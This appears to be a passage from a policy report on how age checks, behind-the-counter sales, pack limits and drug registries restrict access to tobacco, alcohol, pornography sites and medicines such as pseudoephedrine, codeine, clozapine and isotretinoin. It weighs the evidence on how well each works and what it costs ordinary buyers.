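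Most illegal sales to minors happen because the shop never asks for identification. Among Californian shops, 1.3% of those that checked a photo ID sold anyway, compared with 59.4% of those that did not. About a fifth of shops skipped the check, so they made roughly nine in ten of the illegal sales.

Shop staff also find it harder to judge buyers who are close to the legal age. California tested shops with decoys aged 15 and 16 until 2018, when 5.4% of shops sold to them. In 2019 it switched to decoys aged 18 to 20, and the rate rose to 17.9%. The decoys' ages probably explain much of the rise, because a 19-year-old can easily pass for 21, which a 15-year-old usually can't.

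A low failure rate also looks less impressive to a teenager who is willing to walk. If 14.2% of shops sell to minors and someone tries five at random, the chance that at least one will sell is

1 − (1 − 0.142)⁵ ≈ 53%

Teenagers don't choose at random, either. Once one of them finds a shop that sells, the others soon hear about it.

Many minors get cigarettes and e-cigarettes without buying them from a shop. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Where Do Youth Get Their E-Cigarettes?* (2026) cites a survey from late 2025 in which 39.3% of vapers aged 13 to 17 got e-cigarettes from a friend and 34% had someone else buy them. In England in 2023, friends gave cigarettes to 48% of the pupils who smoked, while 33% bought from shops, according to NHS Digital's *Smoking, Drinking and Drug Use among Young People in England*. Tighter enforcement seems to push minors towards getting these products from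 other people. *Geographical distribution and social determinants of Tobacco 21 policy adoption* reports that shop inspections have reduced purchases by young people, while supply through friends and young adults has grown.

Alcohol reaches minors in much the same way. Drug Policy Facts' *How Young People in the US Illegally Acquired Alcohol for Themselves* cites a survey from 2002 to 2006 in which only 9.3% of underage drinkers had bought their most recent drink themselves. Another 21.6% had paid someone else to buy it, and 25.8% had been given it free by an unrelated adult.

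How minors get alcohol may affect how dangerous their drinking is. In the same survey, underage drinkers who paid for their alcohol averaged 5.9 drinks the last time they drank, compared with 3.9 for those who did not pay. Heavy drinkers may be more willing to pay, so the gap does not prove that free alcohol is safer. But according to NHS Digital, two thirds of English pupils who drink usually do so with their parents, and a glass of wine at dinner is much safer than a bottle of vodka in a park. A shift towards safer drinking helps explain how a drinking age can save lives even though most teenagers still drink.

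### How a website finds out a user's age

Shop assistants can at least see their customers, but for years most websites relied on self-declaration, where the user ticks a box or types in a birth date. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that American law has in effect allowed this, because the federal children's privacy law, which applies to users under 13, generally lets companies take a user's word about age. Newer laws require stronger evidence, which companies can get in four main ways.

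In a document check, the user uploads a passport, driving licence or other official identity document. This is fairly reliable for people who have one, but 2.6 million Americans have no government ID, and another 34.5 million lack an up-to-date one. They are disproportionately young people and people of colour. The company also has to confirm that the document belongs to the user, or a child can borrow a parent's. A linked credit card works similarly and has the same weakness.

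Facial estimation software estimates a user's age from a photo or short video. It doesn't require an identity document, so people without one can use it. It is least useful near the legal age, because people just under 18 look much like people just over 18.

With **device signals**, the phone's operating system sends an app confirmation that the user is above the required age without sharing an exact birth date. Apple uses the date entered when someone sets up the device, ideally with a parent involved, and Google uses data it already holds. One check can serve many apps. A child can get around Apple's check by persuading a parent to enter a false date, and around either company's by using a second phone.

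With **behavioural inference**, the company estimates a user's age from what they talk about, watch or buy. Adults may never notice the check. But a new account has little behaviour to analyse, and an adult who asks for help with school algebra may look like a child.

Companies can combine these methods, for example by asking for a document only when software flags a user as possibly too young. New York's attorney general has issued rules that require annual audits of age verification tools. Audits need to measure the share of minors who get through separately from the share of adults wrongly flagged as minors, because a single "accuracy" figure hides the difference.

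### Ninety minors and ninety adults

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Its age test catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 10% of adults. It therefore flags 90 minors and misses 10. It also flags 90 adults, so half of the people it flags are old enough to use the service.

The even split arises because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If *m* is the share of users who are minors, *c* the share of minors the test catches and *f* the share of adults it wrongly flags, then

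share of flagged users who are minors = *mc* ÷ (*mc* + (1 − *m*)*f*)

On a service where only 1% of users are minors, the same test flags 9 minors and 99 adults per 1,000 users, so one flagged person in 12 is a minor. The test's error rates are the same on both services. A company that quotes a 90% catch rate has therefore said little about how many adults the test will inconvenience.

The usual way to let fewer minors through is to add a safety margin, so that the test passes only people who seem well above the legal age and everyone else has to show a document. For example, American tobacco shops must check the ID of anyone under 30, although the legal age is 21.

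The table shows the effect of a margin by giving the share of people at each age who would have to show a document if the legal age were 18. It assumes facial estimation software that is right on average, with a standard deviation of three years, so about two thirds of its estimates fall within three years of the true age. These accuracy figures are hypothetical and do not describe any particular product.

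| True age | Must appear 18 to pass | Must appear 25 to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 84% | Over 99% |
| 17 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 25% | 95% |
| 25 | 1% | 50% |
| 30 | Under 1% | 5% |

Without a margin above the age limit, 37% of 17-year-olds pass as adults. A seven-year margin stops nearly all of them, but it also requires nearly every 20-year-old to show a document. People in their forties are unaffected, so the burden falls almost entirely on young adults, who are also less likely than older people to have current ID.

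For the service with 1,000 users, suppose a margin raises the number of minors caught from 90 to 99 but also raises the number of adults flagged from 90 to 300. If all the flagged adults can show a document, they face some annoyance and lose some privacy. If 5% of them can't, 15 adults lose access so that nine more minors are stopped. That may be reasonable for pornography, but much less so for a service that people need for work or medical advice.

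An average error rate can also hide unequal treatment by sex or skin tone. Suppose the same software overestimates one group's ages by two years on average. With no margin, 63% of that group's 17-year-olds would pass as adults, instead of 37%. If it underestimated another group's ages by two years, it would flag half of that group's 20-year-olds instead of a quarter. The first error leaves some children unprotected and the second burdens some adults, but the two could cancel out, making the average guess across all users exactly right. An audit therefore has to report how often minors pass and how often adults are flagged in each group, especially among people within a few years of the legal age.

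### Where blocked users go

Pornography sites have provided the first large test of online age checks. By September 2025, more than 20 US states required them, usually on sites where at least a third of the content is pornographic, and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas law. Britain's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" checks from any service that publishes or allows pornography, however small a share of its content that is. The regulator Ofcom began enforcing the act in July 2025.

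Many users tried to get around the rules. Tech Policy Press' *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025) describes research showing that after Louisiana and other states passed their laws, some people began using virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN routes a connection through another place, so a user in Louisiana can appear to be in a state or country without the law. Others moved to sites that ignored the rules. British users' visits to non-compliant sites increased greatly within a month.

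Such figures do not measure how many minors evaded the checks. Traffic counts and search data rarely include users' ages, and many adults would rather install a VPN than upload a passport to a pornography site. A surge in VPN use could therefore come mostly from adults protecting their privacy. To learn about minors, researchers would have to survey them or test the online checks with underage decoys, as states do in tobacco shops.

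The two kinds of evasion do different amounts of harm. Someone who uses a VPN usually reaches the same site, so the law has failed for that person. Someone who moves to a non-compliant site may find more extreme material and weaker moderation, which leaves them worse off than with no law. In a hypothetical example, an age check blocks 100 visits by minors. Thirty never happen, 40 go ahead through a VPN, and 30 move to a site that does twice as much harm per visit. The total harm is 40 + (30 × 2) = 100, the same as before. Yet the compliant site would record 100 fewer local visits, which a regulator could easily mistake for success.

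The balance is better if many of the minors were not looking for pornography. A check will probably stop a ten-year-old who follows a bad link, since the child won't have a VPN ready, but a 16-year-old who wants to get in will probably succeed. Online checks may therefore protect younger children much better than older teenagers, and an evaluation that groups all minors together would not show this difference.

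Similar evasion is likely if legislators impose age checks on chatbots. Tech Policy Press warns that restrictions could push children towards offshore companies or open-weight models, which may have the fewest safeguards. A teenager who is refused alcohol at a shop must find someone else to supply it, but can find an unregulated website with a quick search. The lives saved by the drinking age are therefore weak evidence that an online age limit would work as well.

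In December 2025, Australia began requiring major social media platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Platforms can count the accounts they close, but a closed account doesn't mean a child has left the platform, just as a refused sale doesn't mean a minor has gone without the product. The child may open another account with a false birth date, borrow a sister's or watch videos without logging in. The law's supporters hope children will sleep better and feel less anxious, but even those who leave the platforms may not see these benefits.

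Researchers could also use Carpenter and Dobkin's method to compare Australians just under and just over 16 on measures such as sleep or hospital visits for self-harm. The comparison would miss any benefit that comes from a whole class being offline together, since a child who turns 16 joins a network that most of their younger friends still cannot use. Finding no difference at 16 could mean either that social media does little harm or that the younger children never stopped using it. To distinguish between these explanations, an Australian study would have to measure how much time children on each side of 16 spend on social media, as Carpenter and Dobkin did by measuring drinking as well as deaths.

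## What do behind-the-counter sales achieve?

A behind-the-counter rule can limit how much each customer buys, which an age limit does not. The best-studied example is pseudoephedrine, the decongestant in many cold medicines, which illegal laboratories can turn into methamphetamine. American limits on its sale closed many laboratories but did not measurably reduce methamphetamine use. Britain's limit on the size of paracetamol packs is much weaker, but it has probably saved lives.

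### Identity checks, logbooks and caps

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 US states restricted sales of pseudoephedrine. Congress added national rules in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which took effect in stages during 2006. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets out these rules in *CMEA General Information* (2006). Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Customers must show photo identification and sign a logbook, giving their name, address and the time of sale. The seller adds the product and quantity, and must keep the entry for at least two years. A customer who writes a false entry risks up to five years in prison.

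A person may buy at most 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The monthly cap equals 366 of the common 30-milligram tablets, or about 12 a day, so few people with a cold will reach it. Sellers must enforce the daily cap, but buyers are responsible for staying within the monthly one.

### Fewer laboratories, but no less methamphetamine

Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014), in *Are supply-side drug control efforts effective?*, compared states with and without a behind-the-counter law month by month, and estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Police found an average of 13.9 laboratories a month in each state before the laws, and about five fewer afterwards. The real fall may have been larger, since some police forces used the new logbooks to find laboratories they would otherwise have missed.

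Methamphetamine use did not change. No survey was large enough to show monthly changes by state, so Dobkin and colleagues used drug test results from employees and hospital patients. In the workplace tests, the estimated effect was close to zero, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than a tenth. The hospital results were less precise but showed no significant change. The price did not rise and the purity did not drop, although both had happened for a while after a much bigger disruption to supply in the mid-1990s. Arrests for selling and possessing the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine stayed about the same.

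The most likely explanation is imports. The DEA estimated that smaller domestic laboratories supplied only about 35% of the methamphetamine Americans consumed in 2004. Large producers in Mexico could replace what those laboratories stopped making. Between 2004 and 2006, seizures of the drug at the south-western border rose 19% and seizures of laboratories in Mexico rose 35%. These figures are only suggestive, because seizures also depend on how hard police look.

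Closing a methamphetamine laboratory helps even if its customers buy from someone else, because laboratories catch fire, contaminate the buildings they occupy and endanger anyone who lives there. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a federal audit of the restrictions, cites police reports of more than 21,000 children affected by the laboratories from 2002 to 2011. The sales limits protected some of these bystanders but did little for people addicted to methamphetamine.

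Even the fall in laboratories did not last. Dobkin and colleagues' laboratory data stop in March 2008, near the low point. GAO's count, which also includes dumpsites and seized equipment, fell from more than 24,000 incidents in 2004 to about 7,000 in 2007, then rose above 15,000 in 2010.

### Splitting purchases

Officials gave GAO two main reasons for the rebound. Making the drug in small amounts had become easier, and producers had learned to get around the caps through "smurfing", in which a group of people each buy the legal maximum, often at several shops, and pool their purchases. Organisers have recruited students, homeless people and the elderly.

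Paper logbooks are a poor defence, because each shop sees only its own sales. If every shop applied the monthly cap using its own book, a group could still buy

people × shops × cap

each month. A record that all the shops share removes the number of shops from the sum and leaves

identities × cap

Several states adopted such a record, the electronic system NPLEx. A clerk enters the customer's identification, and the system checks it against purchases in every participating state and displays an instruction to stop the sale if the customer is over the limit. In 2011 it blocked about 435,000 purchases in 11 states, just under 3% of attempts. Not all of these were attempts to supply a laboratory, since a parent buying for a sick family can also hit a limit.

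A shared record stops one person from buying at many pharmacies, but it doesn't stop a group from splitting up the purchases. It also depends on genuine identification, as identity checks for AI cyber tools do. In 2012, police in Tennessee found a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams in nine months, and the system had blocked them only once.

Laboratory incidents kept rising in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. Kentucky began tracking in 2008, and its incidents rose from 442 that year to 1,758 in 2011. GAO concluded that tracking enforces the caps but has not reduced the number of laboratories. The second claim is a little too strong, because nobody knows how many laboratories Kentucky would have had without tracking, but tracking clearly did not solve the problem.

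Blocking sales also makes sales records less useful to detectives. Indiana and Tennessee previously had systems that let buyers exceed the limit and then reported the purchase, which gave police a suspect and grounds for a search warrant. Officers there told GAO that once NPLEx began refusing these sales, people buying for laboratories became harder to identify. A regulator has to decide whether it mainly wants to prevent the purchase or catch the buyer. The choice is not obvious for pseudoephedrine, because blocking one sale makes little difference to a ring that can send someone else.

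### Prescription-only sale in Oregon and Mississippi

Oregon made pseudoephedrine prescription-only in July 2006, and Mississippi followed in July 2010. Mississippi's laboratory incidents then fell by 66% from their peak, to about 321 in 2011. Oregon's had already fallen by nearly 63% before its law and kept falling afterwards.

These results look less impressive when compared with those of neighbouring states. From 2005 to 2011, incidents fell by 76% in California and 94% in Washington, neither of which required a prescription. Three of Mississippi's four neighbours also had large falls between 2009 and 2011. Part of that drop may reflect reduced reporting, because the DEA ran out of money to clean up laboratories for much of 2011, which gave police less reason to report them.

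GAO tried to isolate the effect of Oregon's prescription law with a statistical model that controlled for factors including region, policing and distance from Mexico. It found that the law was associated with a fall of more than 90% in the rate of incidents. Two 2012 studies, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Strauberg and Sharma, had not found this effect. GAO attributes the disagreement to differences in models and data, so its 90% figure deserves some caution. Better evidence comes from Missouri, where towns could pass their own prescription rules. Incidents fell by nearly half in the south-eastern area where most towns had done so, but rose by nearly 7% in the state as a whole.

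Prescription requirements probably reduce local production more than caps, because a ring has to get a doctor to prescribe to each recruit. Police in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no case in which a laboratory had used prescribed pseudoephedrine. Producers went to other states for it instead. People with Mississippi identification made more than 172,000 purchases in neighbouring states that used NPLEx, though some of these buyers were surely treating colds. Arkansas and Alabama responded by restricting sales to people from prescription-only states. Methamphetamine remained easy to find in Oregon, where traffickers brought it in from Mexico and elsewhere.

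### Western Australia and the Czech Republic

Australian pharmacists use a shared record called ProjectSTOP, which shows them a customer's recent purchases and refusals. Western Australia made it compulsory in November 2010. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) analysed 2.57 million pseudoephedrine requests at 572 pharmacies between December 2007 and February 2014, looking for an abrupt change when the mandate took effect.

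Total requests did not change suddenly, but afterwards they fell by about 7% a year, adjusted for population and season. Refusals had been rising by 14% a year and began to fall by 20% a year. The study interprets this as a sign that suspicious customers had given up. That is plausible, but pharmacists might also have become less strict, and the study has no data on laboratories or drug use that could show which explanation is right. Staff refused only 0.9% of requests. They recorded another 2.2% as "safety sales", in which they may hand over the product out of concern for safety. A rule that relies on shop staff to refuse sales therefore depends on their willingness to face angry customers.

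Small home laboratories had supplied the Czech methamphetamine market for decades, mostly using cold medicines from local pharmacies, when the government began tightening sales of those medicines in 2009. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, examined monthly arrests and hospital admissions for poisoning from 2004 to 2016. Because the rules changed gradually, they searched the data for points where the monthly average shifted instead of choosing a date in advance. They ran the same analysis on heroin cases to check for causes common to both drugs.

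Total methamphetamine arrests and poisonings did not shift when the rules changed. Both rose in 2013, arrests from about 112 to 158 a month and poisonings from 2.2 to 4.4, but police had made drugs a priority that year. Arrests of foreign nationals, however, rose from 3.3 a month to 7.8 in mid-2009 and to 14.9 in early 2013. Petruželka and Barták conclude that the rules helped foreign and organised groups replace small producers.

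Petruželka and Barták's evidence that organised groups took over is mixed. The police data for 2009 were missing, so they estimated that year's arrests from the other years, and the first jump in foreign arrests falls in that year. Arrests classed as organised crime peaked at 28.1 a month between early 2008 and early 2010, then dropped to 3.8, which does not look like a takeover. They suggest that producers had stepped up their activity before the rules came in.

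Sales figures from Poland make the displacement easier to believe. *Pseudoephedrine* (Głowacka and Wiela-Hojeńska, 2021) reports that Lower Silesia, on the Czech border, sold 757,000 packs of pseudoephedrine medicines in 2009 and 1.33 million in the first nine months of 2010. Much of this went to Czech methamphetamine producers.

The American pattern of less local production and steady use may be fairly general. Petruželka and Barták cite a 2017 study by Mazerolle and colleagues, which associated electronic tracking in Australia with less methamphetamine production, no change in possession and more supply offences. Tracking may have worked better against laboratories there than in Kentucky because Australian pharmacists must also judge whether the customer needs the medicine, so they can refuse someone recruited to buy it for a laboratory even if that person is under the purchase limit. Arkansas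 gave its pharmacists a similar duty in 2011, and Walmart decided to stop selling the medicine there without a prescription.

### Paracetamol and impulsive acts

In September 1998 the United Kingdom limited packs of paracetamol to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, to reduce deaths from overdose. The rule requires no identity check or record of the sale, so it is a far weaker barrier to a determined buyer than the American law.

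*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) nevertheless estimated that reducing pack sizes prevented 765 deaths in England and Wales over the next 11 years, a reduction of 43%. The estimate comes from an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. Registrations for liver transplants after paracetamol poisoning fell by 61%, but the number of transplants did not clearly fall.

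Researchers dispute whether the smaller packs caused the decline. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) also found that paracetamol deaths had fallen, but so had deaths from other drugs and suicides by other methods, so it could not attribute the decline to the pack limit. Hawton and colleagues later allowed for both trends, and their estimate hardly changed. This is a good answer to the objection, though the limit applied everywhere at once, which left no similar region for comparison. The estimate also assumes that the trend before 1998 would have continued, and it depends more on that assumption the further it is projected. The limit probably saved lives, but the estimate of 765 is less certain than it looks.

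A small obstacle can work here because many overdoses are impulsive. A person in a crisis often uses whatever is in the house, and smaller packs reduce that amount. Going out to buy more takes time. Most people who survive such a crisis do not go on to die by suicide, so a delay of hours can save a life.

Delay does not have this effect on a business. According to GAO, a box of pseudoephedrine that costs $7 or less can sell for $30 to $100 on the illegal market. That margin of at least $23 a box can cover a good deal of queuing, driving and form-filling, and organised buyers pass the cost on. The fall in laboratories after 2004 fits this account. Many small producers were users making their own supply, and some may have given up until someone found a way round the rules.

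### What ordinary buyers pay

Honest customers make no illegal profit to compensate them for the inconvenience of these restrictions. In *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*, Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015) asked 2,000 Americans recruited online to choose between hypothetical cold medicines with different prices and restrictions. From these choices, they estimated that a box had to be $9.68 cheaper for people to accept behind-the-counter sale, and $14.17 cheaper for them to accept a prescription requirement. Multiplied by the number of boxes sold nationwide for legitimate use in 2010, those amounts come to about $550 million a year for behind-the-counter sale and $810 million for prescriptions.

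These figures are probably too high. A box cost about $10 in Mississippi in 2009, according to GAO's sales data, so respondents were in effect willing to pay double to avoid a trip to the counter. People answering hypothetical questions may not think hard about prices. Respondents also appeared to like purchase limits, which suggests that some did not interpret the options as intended. However, the survey may understate the burden of showing identification. It found no significant burden, but people who lack identification are probably underrepresented among paid online workers.

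Even so, the estimate can be used to calculate a cost per laboratory. Dobkin and colleagues' figure of five fewer laboratories per state each month is roughly 3,100 a year nationwide. At $550 million, the inconvenience to ordinary customers comes to about $180,000 for each laboratory that police would otherwise have found, or $90,000 if the true inconvenience was half as large. Avoiding a typical initial clean-up, which GAO puts at $2,500 to $10,000, would not justify either sum, but one provider reported treatment costs above $2 million each for two burned patients. The restriction is therefore worth its cost only if it prevents enough of these rare, severe accidents.

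Customers could avoid the counter by buying phenylephrine, which manufacturers put into many cold medicines because nobody can make methamphetamine from it. But phenylephrine pills do not relieve congestion. In 2007, an advisory committee to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged the standard dose effective. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Proposal to Remove Oral Phenylephrine from the OTC Monograph* reports that another panel voted unanimously in September 2023 that the evidence did not support this, and agreed that the data did not show a higher dose to be safe and effective. The FDA then proposed withdrawing its approval for oral phenylephrine as a nonprescription decongestant.

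Many people seem to have suspected that phenylephrine worked no better than a placebo. In Mississippi, annual sales of pseudoephedrine fell from about 749,000 units to 191,000 after the prescription law, but phenylephrine sales also fell slightly. Some of the former pseudoephedrine buyers had been supplying drug laboratories, and some now shopped in other states. The rest found another remedy or put up with a blocked nose. People who did switch to phenylephrine spent money on an ineffective drug, a cost that Finlay and colleagues' estimate for counter sales leaves out.

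## What happens when a product moves from one tier to another?

Comparing pseudoephedrine with paracetamol reveals little about which rule works better, because the two drugs differ in so many other ways. A product that changes tier gives a cleaner test, because the product itself stays the same. But regulators tend to tighten rules when misuse is rising and loosen them when doctors and patients complain, so an existing trend can look like an effect of the move.

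### Codeine goes from the pharmacist to the doctor

Until February 2018, Australian pharmacists could sell some codeine tablets without a prescription. These tablets combined up to 15 milligrams of codeine, an opioid painkiller, with paracetamol or ibuprofen. The TGA then made them prescription-only because people were misusing them and becoming dependent.

Codeine poisonings fell by 51% over the next year, and those involving low-strength tablets fell by 79%, according to Painaustralia's *Codeine use and harms in Australia*, a summary of University of Sydney research. Poisonings with stronger codeine or other opioids did not increase. The figures come from calls to the New South Wales poisons centre. The 51% could be off by about 28 percentage points either way, though even a 23% fall would be a good result.

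Most people who had bought codeine without a prescription did not start getting it from a doctor when Australia made it prescription-only. *Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) found that general practices in Victoria prescribed codeine to an extra 76 people per 10,000 in the month after the change. *Changes in sales of analgesics to pharmacies after codeine was rescheduled* (Schaffer, Cairns and colleagues, 2020) estimated that, for every 10,000 people nationally, monthly sales of prescription codeine rose by 2,247 tablets. That replaced only about 11% of the roughly 20,700 tablets that pharmacies had been buying each month to sell without a prescription.

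Many people seem to have switched to ordinary painkillers. Monthly sales of plain paracetamol rose by 41,415 tablets per 10,000 people, but the estimates probably exaggerate the switch, partly because paracetamol comes in much larger packs than codeine did. The method also assumes that total sales of nonprescription painkillers, which had been falling by 1,457 tablets a month before the TGA announced its decision, would have kept falling during the 13 months before the rule took effect. That assumption accounts for about half of the estimated rise in total sales.

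*The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* followed regular codeine users and found that they were taking less paracetamol and ibuprofen a year later. This makes sense if they had been taking one or the other with every codeine tablet. Paracetamol can cause liver failure in overdose, but it does not cause dependence, so the shift was probably towards something safer.

Wastewater gives a better measure of what people took than pharmacy orders do. *A wastewater-based evaluation of the effectiveness of codeine control measures in Australia* (2022) found that codeine consumption fell by about 37%, while sales fell by almost 50%. Stockpiling may explain part of the gap. The TGA gave more than a year's notice, and in August 2017 sales of nonprescription codeine were nearly twice the level expected from the earlier trend. Consumption fell by 32% in regional areas and 38% in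 cities, even though people in regional areas had been using about 40% more per head.

The change worked well largely because codeine had a good legal substitute. At recommended doses, paracetamol or ibuprofen alone relieves pain almost as well as the low-strength codeine combinations. Americans who gave up pseudoephedrine, by contrast, were left with phenylephrine, which does not work. Other countries may not get the same result. A global review cited in the study of regular codeine users found that people commonly moved to other substances when a medicine became harder to get.

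### Nicotine vapes and the shops outside the system

Australia's rules for nicotine vapes have been much less successful. Smokers had been importing vapes from overseas websites until October 2021, when, according to *Australian general practitioners' knowledge, attitudes and prescribing intentions for e-cigarettes*, buyers began to need a prescription whether they bought nicotine vapes in Australia or abroad. *Mapping Access to Nicotine Vaping Products for Smoking Cessation* reports that further reforms in July 2024 restricted flavours, ingredients and packaging and raised the penalties for unlawful supply. In October 2024 the government let pharmacists supply vapes without a prescription, which put vapes in the tier that codeine had left in 2018. Lawful supply is still only for people trying to quit smoking.

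Most young vapers could not honestly have qualified for a prescription. *Access to E‐Cigarettes Is Easy in a Regional Area in Australia* cites a 2022–23 survey in which 57.6% of people aged 18 to 24 who had ever vaped had not smoked first. Daily vaping in major cities rose from 1.1% in 2019 to 3.9% in 2022–23, and *Clearing the fog* cites a fourfold rise in vaping among high school students over five years. These increases began before the prescription rule, so they don't prove that it backfired, but the rule did not keep vapes away from young people.

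One reason was a loophole that let shops in most of Australia sell nicotine-free vapes until 2024, though inspectors cannot tell these from nicotine vapes by looking. *Clearing the fog* reports that 60% of cartridges labelled "nicotine-free" contained nicotine. The 2024 reforms closed the loophole by bringing all vapes into the pharmacy system, but illegal sellers did not need it. The young people interviewed for the regional study found vapes easy to get.

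The effects of the 2024 reforms are harder to determine. *National Wastewater Surveillance of Illicit Tobacco and Vaping Use Trends in Australia* found that vapes and nicotine replacement products, such as patches, supplied a growing share of the nicotine Australians consumed. That trend could reflect teenagers taking up vaping, smokers switching to patches, or both. Nicotine from smuggled vapes is also indistinguishable in wastewater from nicotine bought at a pharmacy, and most of the figures on young people predate the reforms.

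Codeine and vapes differ mainly in who supplied them. Drug companies made the codeine tablets and pharmacies sold them, so both complied when the law changed. Importers and corner shops were already selling vapes outside the medicines system, and a new rule for pharmacies did little to stop them. Adults who find the pharmacy too much trouble can also turn to the obvious legal substitute, cigarettes, which are more harmful than vapes and sold in ordinary shops.

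### Emergency contraception reaches the open shelf

The United States, by contrast, loosened access to emergency contraceptive pills. *Changes in use of emergency contraceptive pills in the United States* dates their arrival as a prescription product to 1999. According to *Trends in Encounters for Emergency Contraception in US Emergency Departments, 2006-2020*, the FDA let adults buy them without a prescription in August 2006 and extended this to minors in 2013. A federal court had forced the age limit down to 17 in 2009 and ordered its removal in 2013.

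The age limit also burdened adults. Pharmacies had to keep the pills behind the counter to check each buyer's age, so even a woman of 30 needed identification and an open pharmacy. Delay may save someone who is considering an overdose, but these pills work for only about four days after sex, and waiting for a doctor or for a pharmacy to open can make them useless.

*Demographic and health impacts of women's bodily autonomy* reviews studies of places that dropped the prescription requirement for emergency contraceptive pills. Most found that use increased, and one found that women got the pills sooner after sex, but most found no change in pregnancies or births. One study found more births, perhaps because some women came to rely on emergency pills instead of regular contraception. *Long-term abortion and birth rates for 14- to 25-year-olds* likewise reports that earlier research found no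 consistent change in abortions or births, apart from a fall in abortions among American adolescents.

National birth rates may be too broad a measure to show an effect. Only about one in nine sexually active American women had ever used emergency contraception in 2006 to 2010, so even a pill that worked well for each of them would barely change the total. The studies give little support to the expectation that open sale would prevent large numbers of unwanted pregnancies. They give even less support to the restriction, because a rule that burdens buyers has to prevent some harm to be justified, and removing this one caused no clear harm.

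### Clozapine without its registry

Clozapine, a much more dangerous drug, treats schizophrenia that has not responded to other medicines, but it can destroy the white blood cells that fight infection. In the FDA slides *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products*, Farchione (2024) cites a 1977 Finnish study that attributed 16 such cases to the drug, seven of them fatal. Among patients whose blood is tested regularly, about 1% develop the condition, and in the studies reviewed no more than 6% of those who developed it died.

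From 1989, the United States tied the supply of clozapine to regular blood tests. Patients needed a test every week for the first six months, then every two weeks, and then every month. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to enrol in a registry, and a pharmacist was supposed to see an up-to-date result before handing over the drug.

The registry never worked as designed. In 2015 the manufacturers merged six registries into one, and the new website had so many problems that the FDA told pharmacists to dispense without the checks. A year later, the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would lose access to clozapine if the system required a current test result. The FDA could hardly enforce a safety rule that would deny treatment to about half the people it was meant to protect. It restored some of the requirements, but stopped enforcing them again in November 2021 after another relaunch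 failed.

Even while the FDA enforced some of the requirements, many patients went untested. In insurance data from 2010 to 2015, 15.8% of new courses of clozapine had no recorded blood test in the first six months. By 2020–21 the figure was 21.9%. Some of these patients may have had tests that never reached the database, but the registry did not guarantee testing.

In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that reporting test results was unnecessary for safe use. Most of them trusted doctors to keep testing, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). The dissenter would have kept a simpler version of the reporting for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. This would have been a sensible compromise, although in a study of American veterans about a fifth of severe cases occurred after more than two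 years of treatment.

FDA's *Information on Clozapine* (2025) announced on 24 February 2025 that the agency no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme. The programme formally ended on 13 June, but the FDA (2025) still recommends the blood tests.

*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of about 200,000 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder. The average rate of new clozapine prescriptions rose from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 patients a month. The monthly rate climbed gradually rather than jumping when the FDA made its announcement, and reached 26.45 in April 2026.

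This benefit may be smaller than it looks. The number of new clozapine patients fell from 154 to 140 a month, and the rate rose only because the pool of patients in the database shrank faster. Pharmacists had also been free to dispense without the checks since 2021, so the announcement removed paperwork and worry more than a legal barrier. Still, at least 65% of patients were taking part in the registry before it ended, so the amount of paperwork removed was substantial. The share of patients receiving clozapine rose only from 6% to 7%, which suggests that the registry was not the main obstacle. The study did not measure infections or deaths, so it cannot show whether ending the programme was safe.

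### When the checking system locks people out

Isotretinoin clears severe acne but causes severe birth defects if taken during pregnancy. Everyone who takes it in the United States must enrol in a registry called iPLEDGE. IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), from the drug's manufacturers, describes the steps for a patient who can become pregnant. She takes a pregnancy test, spends at least 30 days using two forms of contraception or abstaining from sex, and takes a second test. She then answers questions about the risks. The pharmacist must get authorization from the system and hand over the drug within seven days of the second test. The testing, counselling and authorization repeat every month.

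On 13 December 2021 the manufacturers moved iPLEDGE to a new contractor. The old one had left at short notice, and its encrypted passwords could not be transferred to the new system. Doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and their calls overwhelmed the help centre. Laura Bush, a physician assistant, called 22 times without getting an answer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accutane Scripts Stalled for Weeks After Safety System Revamp* (2022). She told the reporter that some people were locked out for weeks. Dermatology Times' *Nearly two thirds still locked out of iPLEDGE* describes a reader poll in which two thirds had no access, though people with a complaint are the most likely to answer such a poll. According to MDedge's *FDA updates status of iPLEDGE access problems*, a month passed before the manufacturers could report that most users should be able to log in.

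The lockout stopped treatment for patients who had met every requirement. It also affected men and other patients who could not become pregnant, for whom withholding the drug prevented almost no harm. Similar problems had occurred before. Epps (2023), in *Isotretinoin Background and Regulatory History*, notes that the original launch in 2006 also overloaded the call centre and led to many refused prescriptions.

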